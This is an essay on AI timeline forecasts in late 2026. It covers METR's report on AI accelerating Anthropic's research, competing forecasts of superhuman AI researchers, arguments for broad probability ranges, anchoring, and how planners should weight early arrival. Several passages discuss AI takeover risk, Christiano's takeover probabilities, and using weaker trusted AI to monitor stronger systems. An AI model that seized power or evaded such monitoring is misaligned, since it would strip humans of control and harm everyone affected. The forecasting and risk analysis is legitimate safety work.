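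The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR called these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. METR (2026) had found a similar gap in a survey published in May, where respondents reported working three times as fast but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

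Anthropic received a report of about 100 pages and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters most for what happens next. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it lists the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

There are reasons to trust that judgement. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It has also criticised Anthropic before, concluding in May that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk,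 but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### From a doubled pace to a date in 2027

Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI alone is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Progress at 1.9x is 0.9 above the old rate, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, which roughly matches their estimate. They stress that this is a far bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments, so labour has to increase by much more than 1.7 times to speed up overall progress that much.

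Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November 2026. The authors responded by estimating the date of a SAR in several ways:

- Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the rising share of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated gives late 2027.
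- Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the existing model that reach 1.7x by November 2026 gives a median of February 2027.

The February date deserves the least weight. It comes from a small minority of runs of a model that had just missed badly, for reasons that are not well understood. If the model's structure is wrong, the runs that happened to match November's figure may be poor guides to 2027. The date also moves later when the runs must match a speed-up of only 1.2x in May.

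Readers should also have some doubt about a result that had less than a 4% chance under a model. METR's range includes a true acceleration of 1.3x. With the same 80% share, AI would then add only about 24% to the pace, close to the 1.2x that the group tried for May. A careful reader would therefore move partway towards the new dates and keep some probability on METR's estimate being too high.

The forecast also depends on research taste, the ability to choose well when nobody can check the answer until much later. METR's measurements largely miss this because the benchmark index mostly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check. In the median run that matched 1.7x, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. But Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, with few fully autonomous contributions. Both may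 be true, but anyone who thinks taste lags well behind benchmark scores should put the SAR later than these extrapolations do.

### Whether the acceleration will compound

Acceleration compounds if faster research produces better AI soon enough to speed up the research again. People who doubt that this is happening often accept that progress is faster now but dispute the cause. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new technique like that can raise the pace once without setting off a feedback loop.

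Around the same time, Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and Anthropic might have achieved that result through an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not sustain. METR's report covers several later models and rules out faster growth in compute as the cause, which considerably weakens that explanation. It weakens Epoch AI's explanation less, since METR also thinks that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025.

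The technologist Ramez Naam argued in September that an intelligence explosion would show up in AI's performance on real research work. In his reading, OpenAI's results on such tasks showed no improvement. METR's later report doesn't fully address his argument, because METR relied on well-specified tasks.

Coding shows how a bottleneck can limit the loop. If engineers spend half their time writing code and half on other work, instant coding can at most double what they finish. People at METR disagree about how tight this limit is. Thomas Kwa, who has modelled how much the growth in Anthropic's code output should speed up its research, says the assumptions are his own and some colleagues reject them. One reader of his post said his team could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

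The SAR date depends less on compounding than the TED-AI forecast does. The straight-line extrapolation assumes no further acceleration and still reaches a SAR in 2027, so someone who rejects compounding can accept that date if they also accept the authors' estimate of AI's current research taste. The forecast of a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 is harder to accept without compounding. If a SAR arrives late in 2027, AI has only months to go from beating the best researchers to beating top experts in virtually every field, which is hard without further acceleration.

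Mowshowitz thinks the shift towards shorter timelines is right but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. He points out that small changes in an accelerating trend can shift the date dramatically. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were no deliberate slowdown and still nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He also thinks that many of the people who made large revisions in November should have made them months earlier, when OpenAI and Anthropic were already describing the acceleration.

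### Paul Christiano's forecast

Another prominent forecast of a short timeline that month came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and later ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but was speaking only for himself. In an interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he said there was "a reasonable chance" that within a year companies will produce AI much better than humans at almost everything. He added that humans would have very little chance of competing with such systems or controlling them.

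Several estimates attributed to Christiano describe different events. In *Paul Christiano*, his interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports his view that, if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his estimate of the chance that AI will actually take over next year. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) put the chance of a takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, but give no date. Only the one-in-three figure is a timeline. The 10% is lower because a system able to overthrow a government might never try, or might fail.

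In the second of three public lectures that month, he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and a material risk within six to 18 months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He based this partly on mathematics, where in his view AI produced more advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had. He asked what would happen if AI did the same in machine learning, which resembles mathematics. He granted that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

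Christiano's forecast has some extra weight because he has not always expected a sudden jump. He wrote a well-known essay arguing that the transition to powerful AI would be fairly gradual. Even so, his one-in-three chance within a year leaves most of the probability for later.

### What insiders know and what they gain

Kokotajlo and colleagues give some weight to company researchers who expect automated AI research soon, but not much, since many other researchers expect it later. They point out that if nobody at the AI companies thought automated coding was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. Some do think so, which must therefore be at least weak evidence in favour.

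Anthropic had an unusually direct commercial interest. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that the company listed its shares on 19 November 2026, two weeks after METR published. Investors may well pay more for a company whose products are improving twice as fast as before. Anthropic invited METR in, supplied the data and decided what the public could read. A company with disappointing numbers would have had less reason to do any of this.

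Other facts fit the suspicion of hype less well. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration then under way. A company trying to exaggerate its speed would be unlikely to understate it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions as a way to protect commercial secrets and avoid giving competitors a road map, but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check.

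The outside forecasters have interests too. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, and an early date makes the case for one more urgent. Their forecast probably came first and led to the advocacy, but readers can't easily tell. Christiano has called for a halt to work on more powerful AI, which is against the commercial interest of the company whose foundation he helps govern, so a financial motive is unlikely to explain his dates.

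Being close to the evidence has not made these forecasters reliably right, either. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its author's probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because progress that year had not been unusually fast. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. If METR is right, the specialists underestimated the pace of progress in 2026, whereas critics usually expect them to overestimate it.

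### Several forecasters, one report

By mid-November, half a dozen well-informed people had short timelines, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it may seem because much of it came from METR. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single influence on their new dates. Cotra, who wrote that the acceleration might lead to superintelligence within a year, works at METR. Häggström was already shortening his timelines that month, and hearing Christiano's interview led him to shorten them further (*Timelines are getting crazy short*, 2026).

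These links predate November. The AI Futures Project built its original model on METR's time horizons, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a timeline model by one of METR's researchers as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's. When Lifland and colleagues estimated coding uplift in August, Kokotajlo drew on Anthropic's staff surveys and a private estimate by Greenblatt, and partly deferred to Greenblatt and Lifland on how fast uplift was growing. If Anthropic's benchmark scores exaggerate its progress, most of these people will have to revise their estimates in the same direction at once.

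Their agreement still makes a plain error in METR's reasoning less likely, because several people with different views read the argument and found it sound. But none of them could check the evidence that Anthropic had removed, so their agreement cannot make that evidence stronger. A planner estimating the size of the acceleration should count them as little more than one source, and the usual formulas for combining forecasts need to be adjusted for this overlap.

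If METR withdrew its report, Lifland would presumably return to forecasting a SAR around 2030. Mowshowitz says he had already made his major revisions and changed little in November, so his forecast rests more on what the companies had been saying since before the report. Christiano would still have the results in mathematics. Mowshowitz and Christiano therefore add some separate support for a short timeline, though less than their prominence suggests, because they watch the same few companies.

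McCandlish has promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, but that analysis will draw on the same internal data. METR's staff or another outside team would add more by spending 11 weeks inside OpenAI or Google and measuring the pace there.

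## The case for a broad distribution instead of a date

Someone who finds the panels and the specialists each partly convincing doesn't have to choose between their dates. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of years, rather than hold short or long timelines, and should plan for the whole range. His own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from three years to a hundred.

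### Ord's argument

Ord starts with the fact that well-informed people still disagree. In February 2025, Amodei said that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, who co-founded Epoch AI, has a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Both sides have moved their dates earlier as AI improved, so neither is ignoring the evidence, but a wide gap remains.

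A forecaster who gives a narrow range must believe that those who disagree are very unlikely to see the question more clearly. If they are equally skilled and informed, the chance that they do is about one half. Ord adds that these people come from different fields and rely on evidence and rules of thumb that no single person can judge well. It is hard to be confident that they are wrong without being able to assess their reasons.

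The forecasters are also less certain than their reputations suggest. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but all three curves rose steeply and then trailed off over decades, and they overlapped considerably. Ord thinks a mix of the three would be a reasonable forecast to use. He also examined leading estimates that Epoch AI compiled in 2023, and every 80% interval spanned at least 50 years. So someone who takes a single year from one of these forecasts is more confident than the forecaster was.

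Even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, gave a wide range in his forecast from early 2026. His median for AI that matches top experts was 2030, four years away, but his 80% interval stretched beyond 2050. Ord points out that almost everyone who hears "four years" will understand it as three to five. But on Kokotajlo's figures, the chance of arrival in that window, 2029 to 2031, was only about 30%.

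Ord imagines explaining the whole curve to a sharp policymaker, who replies that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord thinks this undersells the forecast but summarizes it much better than "four years" does. Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates, but in November he and his co-authors still left a 35–65% chance that AI this capable would not arrive before 2028.

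Wide uncertainty does not justify planning for whichever year is most convenient. Ord describes a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but changes nothing because the experts also think it may stay quiet. Officials also cannot wait for the experts to agree. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is nearly here, when only blunt emergency measures will be left.

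### When disagreement should widen a forecast

*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007) gives a standard philosophical example of disagreement between equals. Two friends work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. They are equally good at this, but one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that each should become much less sure of their own answer and treat the other's as about as likely to be right. If one of them had announced a share larger than the whole bill, the other could reasonably have assumed it was a mistake.

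Disagreement over AGI is harder to handle because the forecasters have not all seen the same evidence. LEAP's experts gave their median of 2050 before METR reported on Anthropic, so someone who has read the report need not treat 2050 as the estimate of an equally informed peer. A forecaster with relevant evidence that others lack can reasonably hold a narrower view than they do, at least until the others have seen that evidence.

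Disagreement among people who have read METR's report is a much better reason for a wide range than disagreement among people who haven't. Lifland and his co-authors think a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is likely in 2027, while Mowshowitz puts the odds somewhat below even. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He uses data from inside OpenAI, where the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would imply.

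Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR saw Anthropic's figures, but its index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Each side has good evidence about a different company and a different kind of work, and neither has shown the other to be wrong, so a careful outsider should give both some weight.

Track records can also justify favoring earlier or later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most, and AI experts by less. If that holds up, weighting every group equally gives late dates too much weight. But 18 months is a short record, and people who forecast near-term capabilities well could still be wrong about how long the last steps to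 AGI will take.

If half of an official's advisers are confident that AGI will arrive in 2028 and the other half are confident of 2050, the average is 2039, a year that none of them considers likely. The official should instead use a broad distribution with substantial probability around both dates, though exactly how much depends on the rule for combining the forecasts.

Giving weight to other people's forecasts doesn't always shift the whole distribution later. In a reply to *Broad Timelines*, Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He said these numbers mostly left out deference to others. Including it made his distribution a bit wider and its median later, but also raised his probability of very short timelines, presumably because some people he respects expect full automation even sooner than he does.

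### Whether Ord's range is too wide

One commenter on *Broad Timelines* wrote that Ord should have narrowed his uncertainty at least to something like Lifland's, and could not tell where Ord's distribution came from. The commenter suspected that the sources behind Ord's later dates were unreliable. Going by the AI Futures Project's numbers at the time, the commenter put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) within ten years at about 50% or more, and therefore thought a project needing twenty years was unlikely to matter.

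Another reader replied that Ord's median of 2038 was only two or three years later than Lifland's in early 2026, which answers part of the complaint. Lifland's range was also wide, with an 80% interval for superintelligence that ran from 2028 to 2165, while Kokotajlo's ran from 2027 to 2195. An official who adopted Lifland's estimate instead of Ord's would have gained little precision about the latest plausible dates.

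An interval of 97 years can still be useful. Ord gives AGI about a 10% chance of arriving within three years, 20% within five and 50% by 2038. A minister could use those figures to decide whether an emergency plan is worth its cost. Most of the interval falls after 2038, and few decisions made now depend on whether AGI arrives in 2070 or 2110.

The commenter has a point that disagreement supports a wide range but doesn't show where the middle should be. Someone could accept every step of Ord's argument and still choose a median of 2031 or 2050. Ord doesn't derive his distribution from a model, so readers can't test the assumptions behind his median of 2038.

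A forecast can also be too vague. One that allows for almost any date is rarely proved wrong, but a forecaster who gave the correct year a 3% chance deserves less credit than one who gave it 20%. Forecasters earn that credit by concentrating probability where the evidence supports it and revising when the evidence changes.

### What November's evidence should have changed

Ord formed his distribution in early 2026, before METR's report. A rough calculation shows how far such a report could move it. The inputs are invented for illustration, except for the starting total of 10%, which matches Ord's figure.

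Suppose a planner in October 2026 thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is already greatly speeding up its own development. If it is, the planner gives transformative AI a 40% chance of arriving within three years, and if it isn't, a 2.5% chance. The overall chance is then 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%.

If findings like METR's are four times as likely when the speed-up is real as when it isn't, the planner's probability that it is real rises from 20% to 50%, and the chance of transformative AI within three years rises to about 21%. For a more skeptical planner, who thinks the findings are only twice as likely, the chance of transformative AI within three years is 15%.

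Anthropic's redactions are not the only reason to doubt METR's estimate. According to Infobae, METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. But METR also thinks its estimate could be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and progress speeds up further.

Both versions of the calculation justify moving a good deal of probability into the next few years, but neither justifies replacing the range with a date, because even the more trusting planner still puts nearly 80% of the probability more than three years away. Ord's distribution should therefore have shifted earlier but stayed broad.

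How far a forecaster should have moved also depends on what they already believed. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says the report changed the minds of some experts who had thought self-improving AI was further off. Mowshowitz had already taken the companies' own statements seriously and moved little. Both reactions can be reasonable, because someone who had given the companies' claims almost no weight had more reason to revise their forecast.

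### Why people remember a single date

Despite the strong case for a range, a single year keeps dominating the discussion, partly because hearing a number affects people's later estimates even when they know it is meaningless.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) showed in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that an arbitrary number can pull people's estimates toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Their subjects watched a wheel of fortune that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. The subjects said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

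In another of their experiments, the anchor came from the subjects' own first steps. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by much too little.

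Anchoring has survived replication better than many findings in psychology. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) tested it in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people. For example, before estimating the distance from San Francisco to New York, some participants were told that it was more than 1,500 miles and others that it was less than 6,000. The effects on this and three similar questions were larger than in the original study. The evidence is weaker for prices. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found that random numbers had very little influence on what people would pay for goods.

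Effort and warnings do little to reduce anchoring. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson et al., 1996) found that the effect persisted despite warnings and a prize for accuracy. Looking for reasons against the anchor works better. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000), German car experts valued a used car after hearing a high or a low figure. The figure pulled their valuations towards it, but much less when the researchers asked them for reasons against it.

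None of these experiments used AI forecasts, so we can only guess how strongly a published year affects other forecasters. Unlike a spin of a wheel, an expert's date contains some information, so it is sensible to move some way towards it. People go wrong when they move further than the expert's reasons justify, or when they remember the year but forget the probability attached to it.

### How "AI 2027" became a prediction

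The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which companies build superhuman AI during 2027. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. Many of them took the title to mean that the authors expected AGI that year, although Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began the first draft in January 2024, and he didn't change it until about two months before publication. Lifland later explained that revising a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work, and that he and his coauthors still thought 2027 was plausible enough. It was also still the single year the group thought most likely.

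The project's form also encouraged the misreading. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that part of the motivation was a lack of good scenarios that followed events all the way through. Such a scenario needs dates, and they tend to be early because a writer can list the expected steps but not unforeseen delays.

Kokotajlo and colleagues described the scenario on its website as "one of many possible futures". But they also called it their best guess and said their goal was predictive accuracy, so a reader could reasonably take it as a forecast. In November 2025, more than seven months after publishing the scenario, they added a note saying that 2027 had been their mode and that their medians were somewhat later.

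The confusion grew in December 2025, when the group published a new model with later dates and several newspapers reported that it had postponed its prediction. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in January 2026, lists the newspapers' mistakes. *The Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that the group was once confident of 2027. *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared the most likely year (the mode) in the old forecast with the new model's output at median settings. *The Washington Post* had also compared that year with Kokotajlo's new median.

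Kokotajlo's figures for AGI show how much the choice between mode and median matters:

| What a reporter compares | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode with mode | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Median with median | 2028 | End of 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Old mode with new median | 2027 | End of 2030 | About 3½ years |

Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later, as the newspapers reported, but they compared his old mode with his new median, which overstated the change in his median by about a year. The four newspapers also attributed the default forecast on the model's website to him, although it used Lifland's settings. Lifland's median for AGI was January 2035, so anyone who compared it with the year in the title and attributed both to Kokotajlo would have reported a delay of more than seven years.

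The AI Futures Project accepted some responsibility, conceding that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and it changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings. In a comment on the clarification, the group said it had written to the contact address of every publication. Only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong with its article.

The same thing could easily happen again. Lifland and colleagues gave their November update the subtitle *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. Readers will remember that more easily than a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, or the condition that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

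In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz warns readers not to treat the new forecasts as assurances and to be ready for the world to look mostly normal in 2029. If 2027 passes quietly, he expects some people to declare every forecaster who considered that year possible "discredited". He compares them to critics of Nate Silver, the election forecaster who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016 when others were almost certain that Hillary Clinton would win. If she had won, Silver would have deserved to lose only a little credibility.

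When a predicted event doesn't happen, how much credibility the forecaster should lose depends on the probability they gave it. Suppose someone trusts Kokotajlo and a sceptic equally, and the sceptic gives TED-AI a 2% chance of arriving before 2028. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave it about 10%. If 2027 passes without TED-AI, the odds in favour of the sceptic become 98 to 90, barely changed from even. With a forecast of 50%, in the middle of November's range, they become 98 to 50, or nearly two to one. The absence of TED-AI by the end of 2027 would therefore be real evidence against the November forecasts, but it would be far from refuting them. It would be weaker evidence if companies or governments had deliberately slowed AI development in the meantime.

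### Reporting a forecast without one date

A forecaster can avoid most of this trouble by giving a few probabilities instead of a year. Quartiles are a good default because they fit in one sentence, such as "a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045", which is how Alexander reports his. The public can probably follow three numbers, though some people doubt it. American universities publish the test scores that mark off the middle half of their students, and teenagers and their parents seem to understand them.

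Probabilities by period are often better for an official with a particular decision to make. The periods should match the decision. A US agency might use presidential terms, and a ministry that budgets every three years might use budget rounds. The last period should be open-ended, so that the probabilities add up to 100% and the chance of a late arrival is hard to overlook.

In conversation, even quartiles may be too much detail. Ord suggests telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. This is less precise, but it still gives listeners a range and a sense of which part is more likely. The years need updating as forecasts change, and after November a speaker would probably choose earlier ones.

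Every version of the forecast should name the milestone and any conditions. A forecaster who assumes that nobody slows development should say so in the same sentence as the probability, because a condition in a footnote will be lost when the forecast is quoted.

Forecasters should also write down their own probabilities before looking at anyone else's. They can then read others' dates, ask why each might be too early or too late, and record a second set of probabilities that takes those dates into account. Publishing both sets would help readers. Greenblatt usually states numbers close to what he would believe without deferring to anyone, because he wants to avoid a cascade in which people defer to each other and the same opinion gets counted several times. A committee only needs to collect written estimates before the discussion starts.

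Forecasters should log each revision with its date and reason. The AI Futures Project has published a history of its members' AGI medians going back to 2018, but some of the reasons are missing. Lifland's median moved from 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024 and 2035 by mid-2024, and he writes that he has forgotten exactly why he made either change. He thinks the larger one was probably due to faster progress than expected, and the other came at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. So even Lifland cannot now say how much of the fifteen-year shift came from evidence rather than from the people around him.

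Kokotajlo's 2018 median of 2070 was reconstructed later from a forecast on Metaculus that gave a 30% chance by 2040. Some of his other early entries are for different events, including the point of no return (his 2020 entry) and the automation of remote jobs (his 2023 entry). A useful log entry would include the milestone, the quartiles, the mode and the reason for any change, whether new evidence, a different method or someone else's opinion.

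## The case for planning mainly for early arrival

A planner with a broad forecast need not put the most effort into the most likely period. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect. Similarly, an official can think AGI is probably more than ten years away and still spend most of their time preparing for it to arrive in three years.

### A rule for dividing effort

The value of work aimed at a given period is the probability that AGI arrives then, times the leverage of the work, times the chance that the work is ready in time. Leverage is how much a unit of work improves the outcome if AGI arrives in that period. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also separates probability from leverage, and focuses on leverage.

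Suppose a planner is choosing between work aimed at early AGI arrival and work aimed at late arrival, and either would be ready in time. If early arrival has a 20% chance and late arrival 80%, the early-focused work takes priority only if it has more than four times (80 ÷ 20) the leverage of the late-focused work. If early arrival has a 50% chance, any advantage in leverage is enough.

| Chance of early arrival | Leverage early-focused work must exceed, relative to late-focused work | A forecast with that chance |
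|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times | Ord: transformative AI within three years |
| 20% | 4 times | Ord: transformative AI within five years |
| 25% | 3 times | Greenblatt: full automation of AI research within two and a half years |
| 50% | Equal | Greenblatt: full automation of AI research within five years |

The chance of finishing each project before AGI arrives can change which one is the better choice. If the early-focused project has only an even chance of being finished in time and the late-focused one is certain to be, the multiple at a 20% chance of early arrival doubles from four to eight. A law that takes four years to pass would help very little if AGI arrived in 2028, however much is at stake.

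The rule also applies to the next hour of work, not the whole budget, because the first efforts on a problem usually achieve the most. Suppose each doubling of the effort spent preparing for either period brings the same improvement, and improvements matter three times as much if arrival is early. With a 20% chance of early arrival, the weights are 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for early arrival and 0.8 for late arrival, so the best plan spends 0.6 / 1.4, or about 43%, of the effort on early arrival. That share exceeds half only if improvements matter more than four times as much when arrival is early.

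### Why early arrival may offer more leverage

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that people trying to reduce existential risk should, other things being equal, prefer to work early and on risks that might come early, partly because more people will probably join the work later. It suggests that the world might be investing too little in scenarios where AI comes soon, which are relatively unlikely but which nobody would have time to address later. For example, only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives in 2028, while people working in 2035 could still prepare for arrival in 2040.

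Greenblatt makes a fuller case in his reply to *Broad Timelines*, where he accepts that forecasts should be broad but thinks most people should focus on short timelines anyway. He expects many more people to work on AI risk later, so each person's contribution counts for more now. Early arrival is also easier to plan for because less will have changed by then. A researcher can guess which companies would build a system that arrives in 2028 and roughly how they would train it, but cannot do this for 2045. Greenblatt also expects people to reason better about events that feel near and concrete.

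His other argument is that early arrival is riskier, and that most work achieves more where the risk is higher. Work can lower a 3% chance of catastrophe by at most three percentage points, but it could lower a 40% chance by much more. Forethought agrees that the risk of AI taking over is probably higher if AGI comes soon, because it expects faster progress in that case, which would leave people less time to use weaker, trusted systems to monitor stronger ones. But it also notes that later arrival could be riskier, because today's AI learns from human writing and so picks up a good understanding of human values, which a later kind of AI might lack.

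Higher risk does not always mean more leverage, though, because more work may not prevent a disaster that is nearly certain. Greenblatt grants that this part of his case depends on his views about how large the risk is and which kinds of work are best.

Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is good. Two people at Forethought estimated how good the future would be without a takeover, depending on when AI research becomes fully automated. One put the value about 30% higher for 2035 than for 2027, and the other about 50% higher, mainly because very fast progress could let a handful of people seize power in the 2027 case. Both gave lower values for 2045 than for 2035, mainly because China and other authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by then.

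On these figures, early-focused work that needs four times the leverage must prevent five to six times as much takeover risk. The estimates are weak evidence, since the estimators warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 look best. Even so, a planner needs to compare more than the amount of risk prevented.

Forethought's advice depends on what a person can contribute. It thinks researchers and policymakers who already know the field should probably focus on early arrival, because they can start at once. It advises funders to aim closer to 2035, because new projects need to hire and train people before they can spend tens of billions of dollars effectively. It tentatively recommends still later dates, such as 2045, to people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover, for example by making AI-assisted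 coups harder.

Greenblatt finds this last point the most appealing argument against his view. He doubts that a large share of work should go to improving the future in this way, or that such work has more leverage if AGI comes late, but says he is very uncertain about both.

### How much of the work carries over

The arithmetic so far assumes that work aimed at the wrong period is wasted. Greenblatt expects early-focused work to stay useful if AGI comes late, and expects late-focused work to help less if AGI comes early. If he is right, early-focused work needs a much smaller advantage to be the better choice.

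Suppose late-focused work is worth 1 if AGI comes late and nothing if it comes early, while early-focused work is worth *L* if AGI comes early and 0.5 if it comes late. With a 20% chance of early arrival, late-focused work has an expected value of 0.8, and early-focused work has an expected value of 0.2*L* + 0.4. Early-focused work is then better once *L* exceeds 2, so the break-even has fallen from four to two.

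Greenblatt gives no data on carry-over, but a team that learns to detect deception in current AI systems, for example, gains skills and tools it can adapt to later ones. Forethought likewise expects work on early scenarios to build a research community that could turn to other problems. But it adds that some work for late arrival cannot be postponed, such as building up AI safety research in China, which will probably take a long time.

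*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* challenges the other half of Greenblatt's claim. If AI systems soon do much of the AI safety research, people could hand them unfinished research programmes to continue. Without such programmes, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. Late-focused research would then have some value even if AGI came early. If it kept a quarter of the value of early-focused work in that case, the break-even in the example would rise from 2 to about 2.7.

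This works best for research. An AI system can continue a half-finished proof, but it can't take over the contacts in the ministry that an official has made during training. Someone also has to be willing to trust the AI with the research and have enough time left to use the results.

### Which probability to use

Ord gives a 20% chance of transformative AI within the next five years, and Greenblatt gives a 50% chance of full automation of AI research in the same period. Transformative AI may come years after AI research is fully automated, so they disagree less than they appear to.

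Greenblatt and Ord still disagree. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt's median was early 2031 for the point at which a leading AI company would do better to fire all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. His median for TED-AI was about three and a half years later, in 2034. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, though his milestone is not obviously harder to reach.

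Planners should use timeline estimates for the milestone after which their work stops helping. For someone trying to influence how AI companies automate their research, that may be Greenblatt's milestone. A labour ministry has until AI changes the job market to prepare, which could be much later.

Another option is to ask when people will make the decisions that matter most. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026), writing for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that these decisions will be spread over the years before and after any milestone. Greenblatt endorsed rough figures for that spread, and tlevin then weighted each period by leverage.

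| Period | Share of decision importance | Assumed leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

Even Greenblatt, who expects AI research to be automated fairly soon, places 60% of the importance after 2032. The years before 2029 get the largest weighted share only because work done then is assumed to have more leverage. That share is still less than half, so on these figures a planner should give priority to preparing for early arrival without dropping preparations for later dates.

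The example in the post is a person deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would then make them 40% more effective until the end of 2036. If they simply assume that AI will transform the world at the end of 2033, the choice is a tie, because seven years of work without the degree would achieve as much as five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness.

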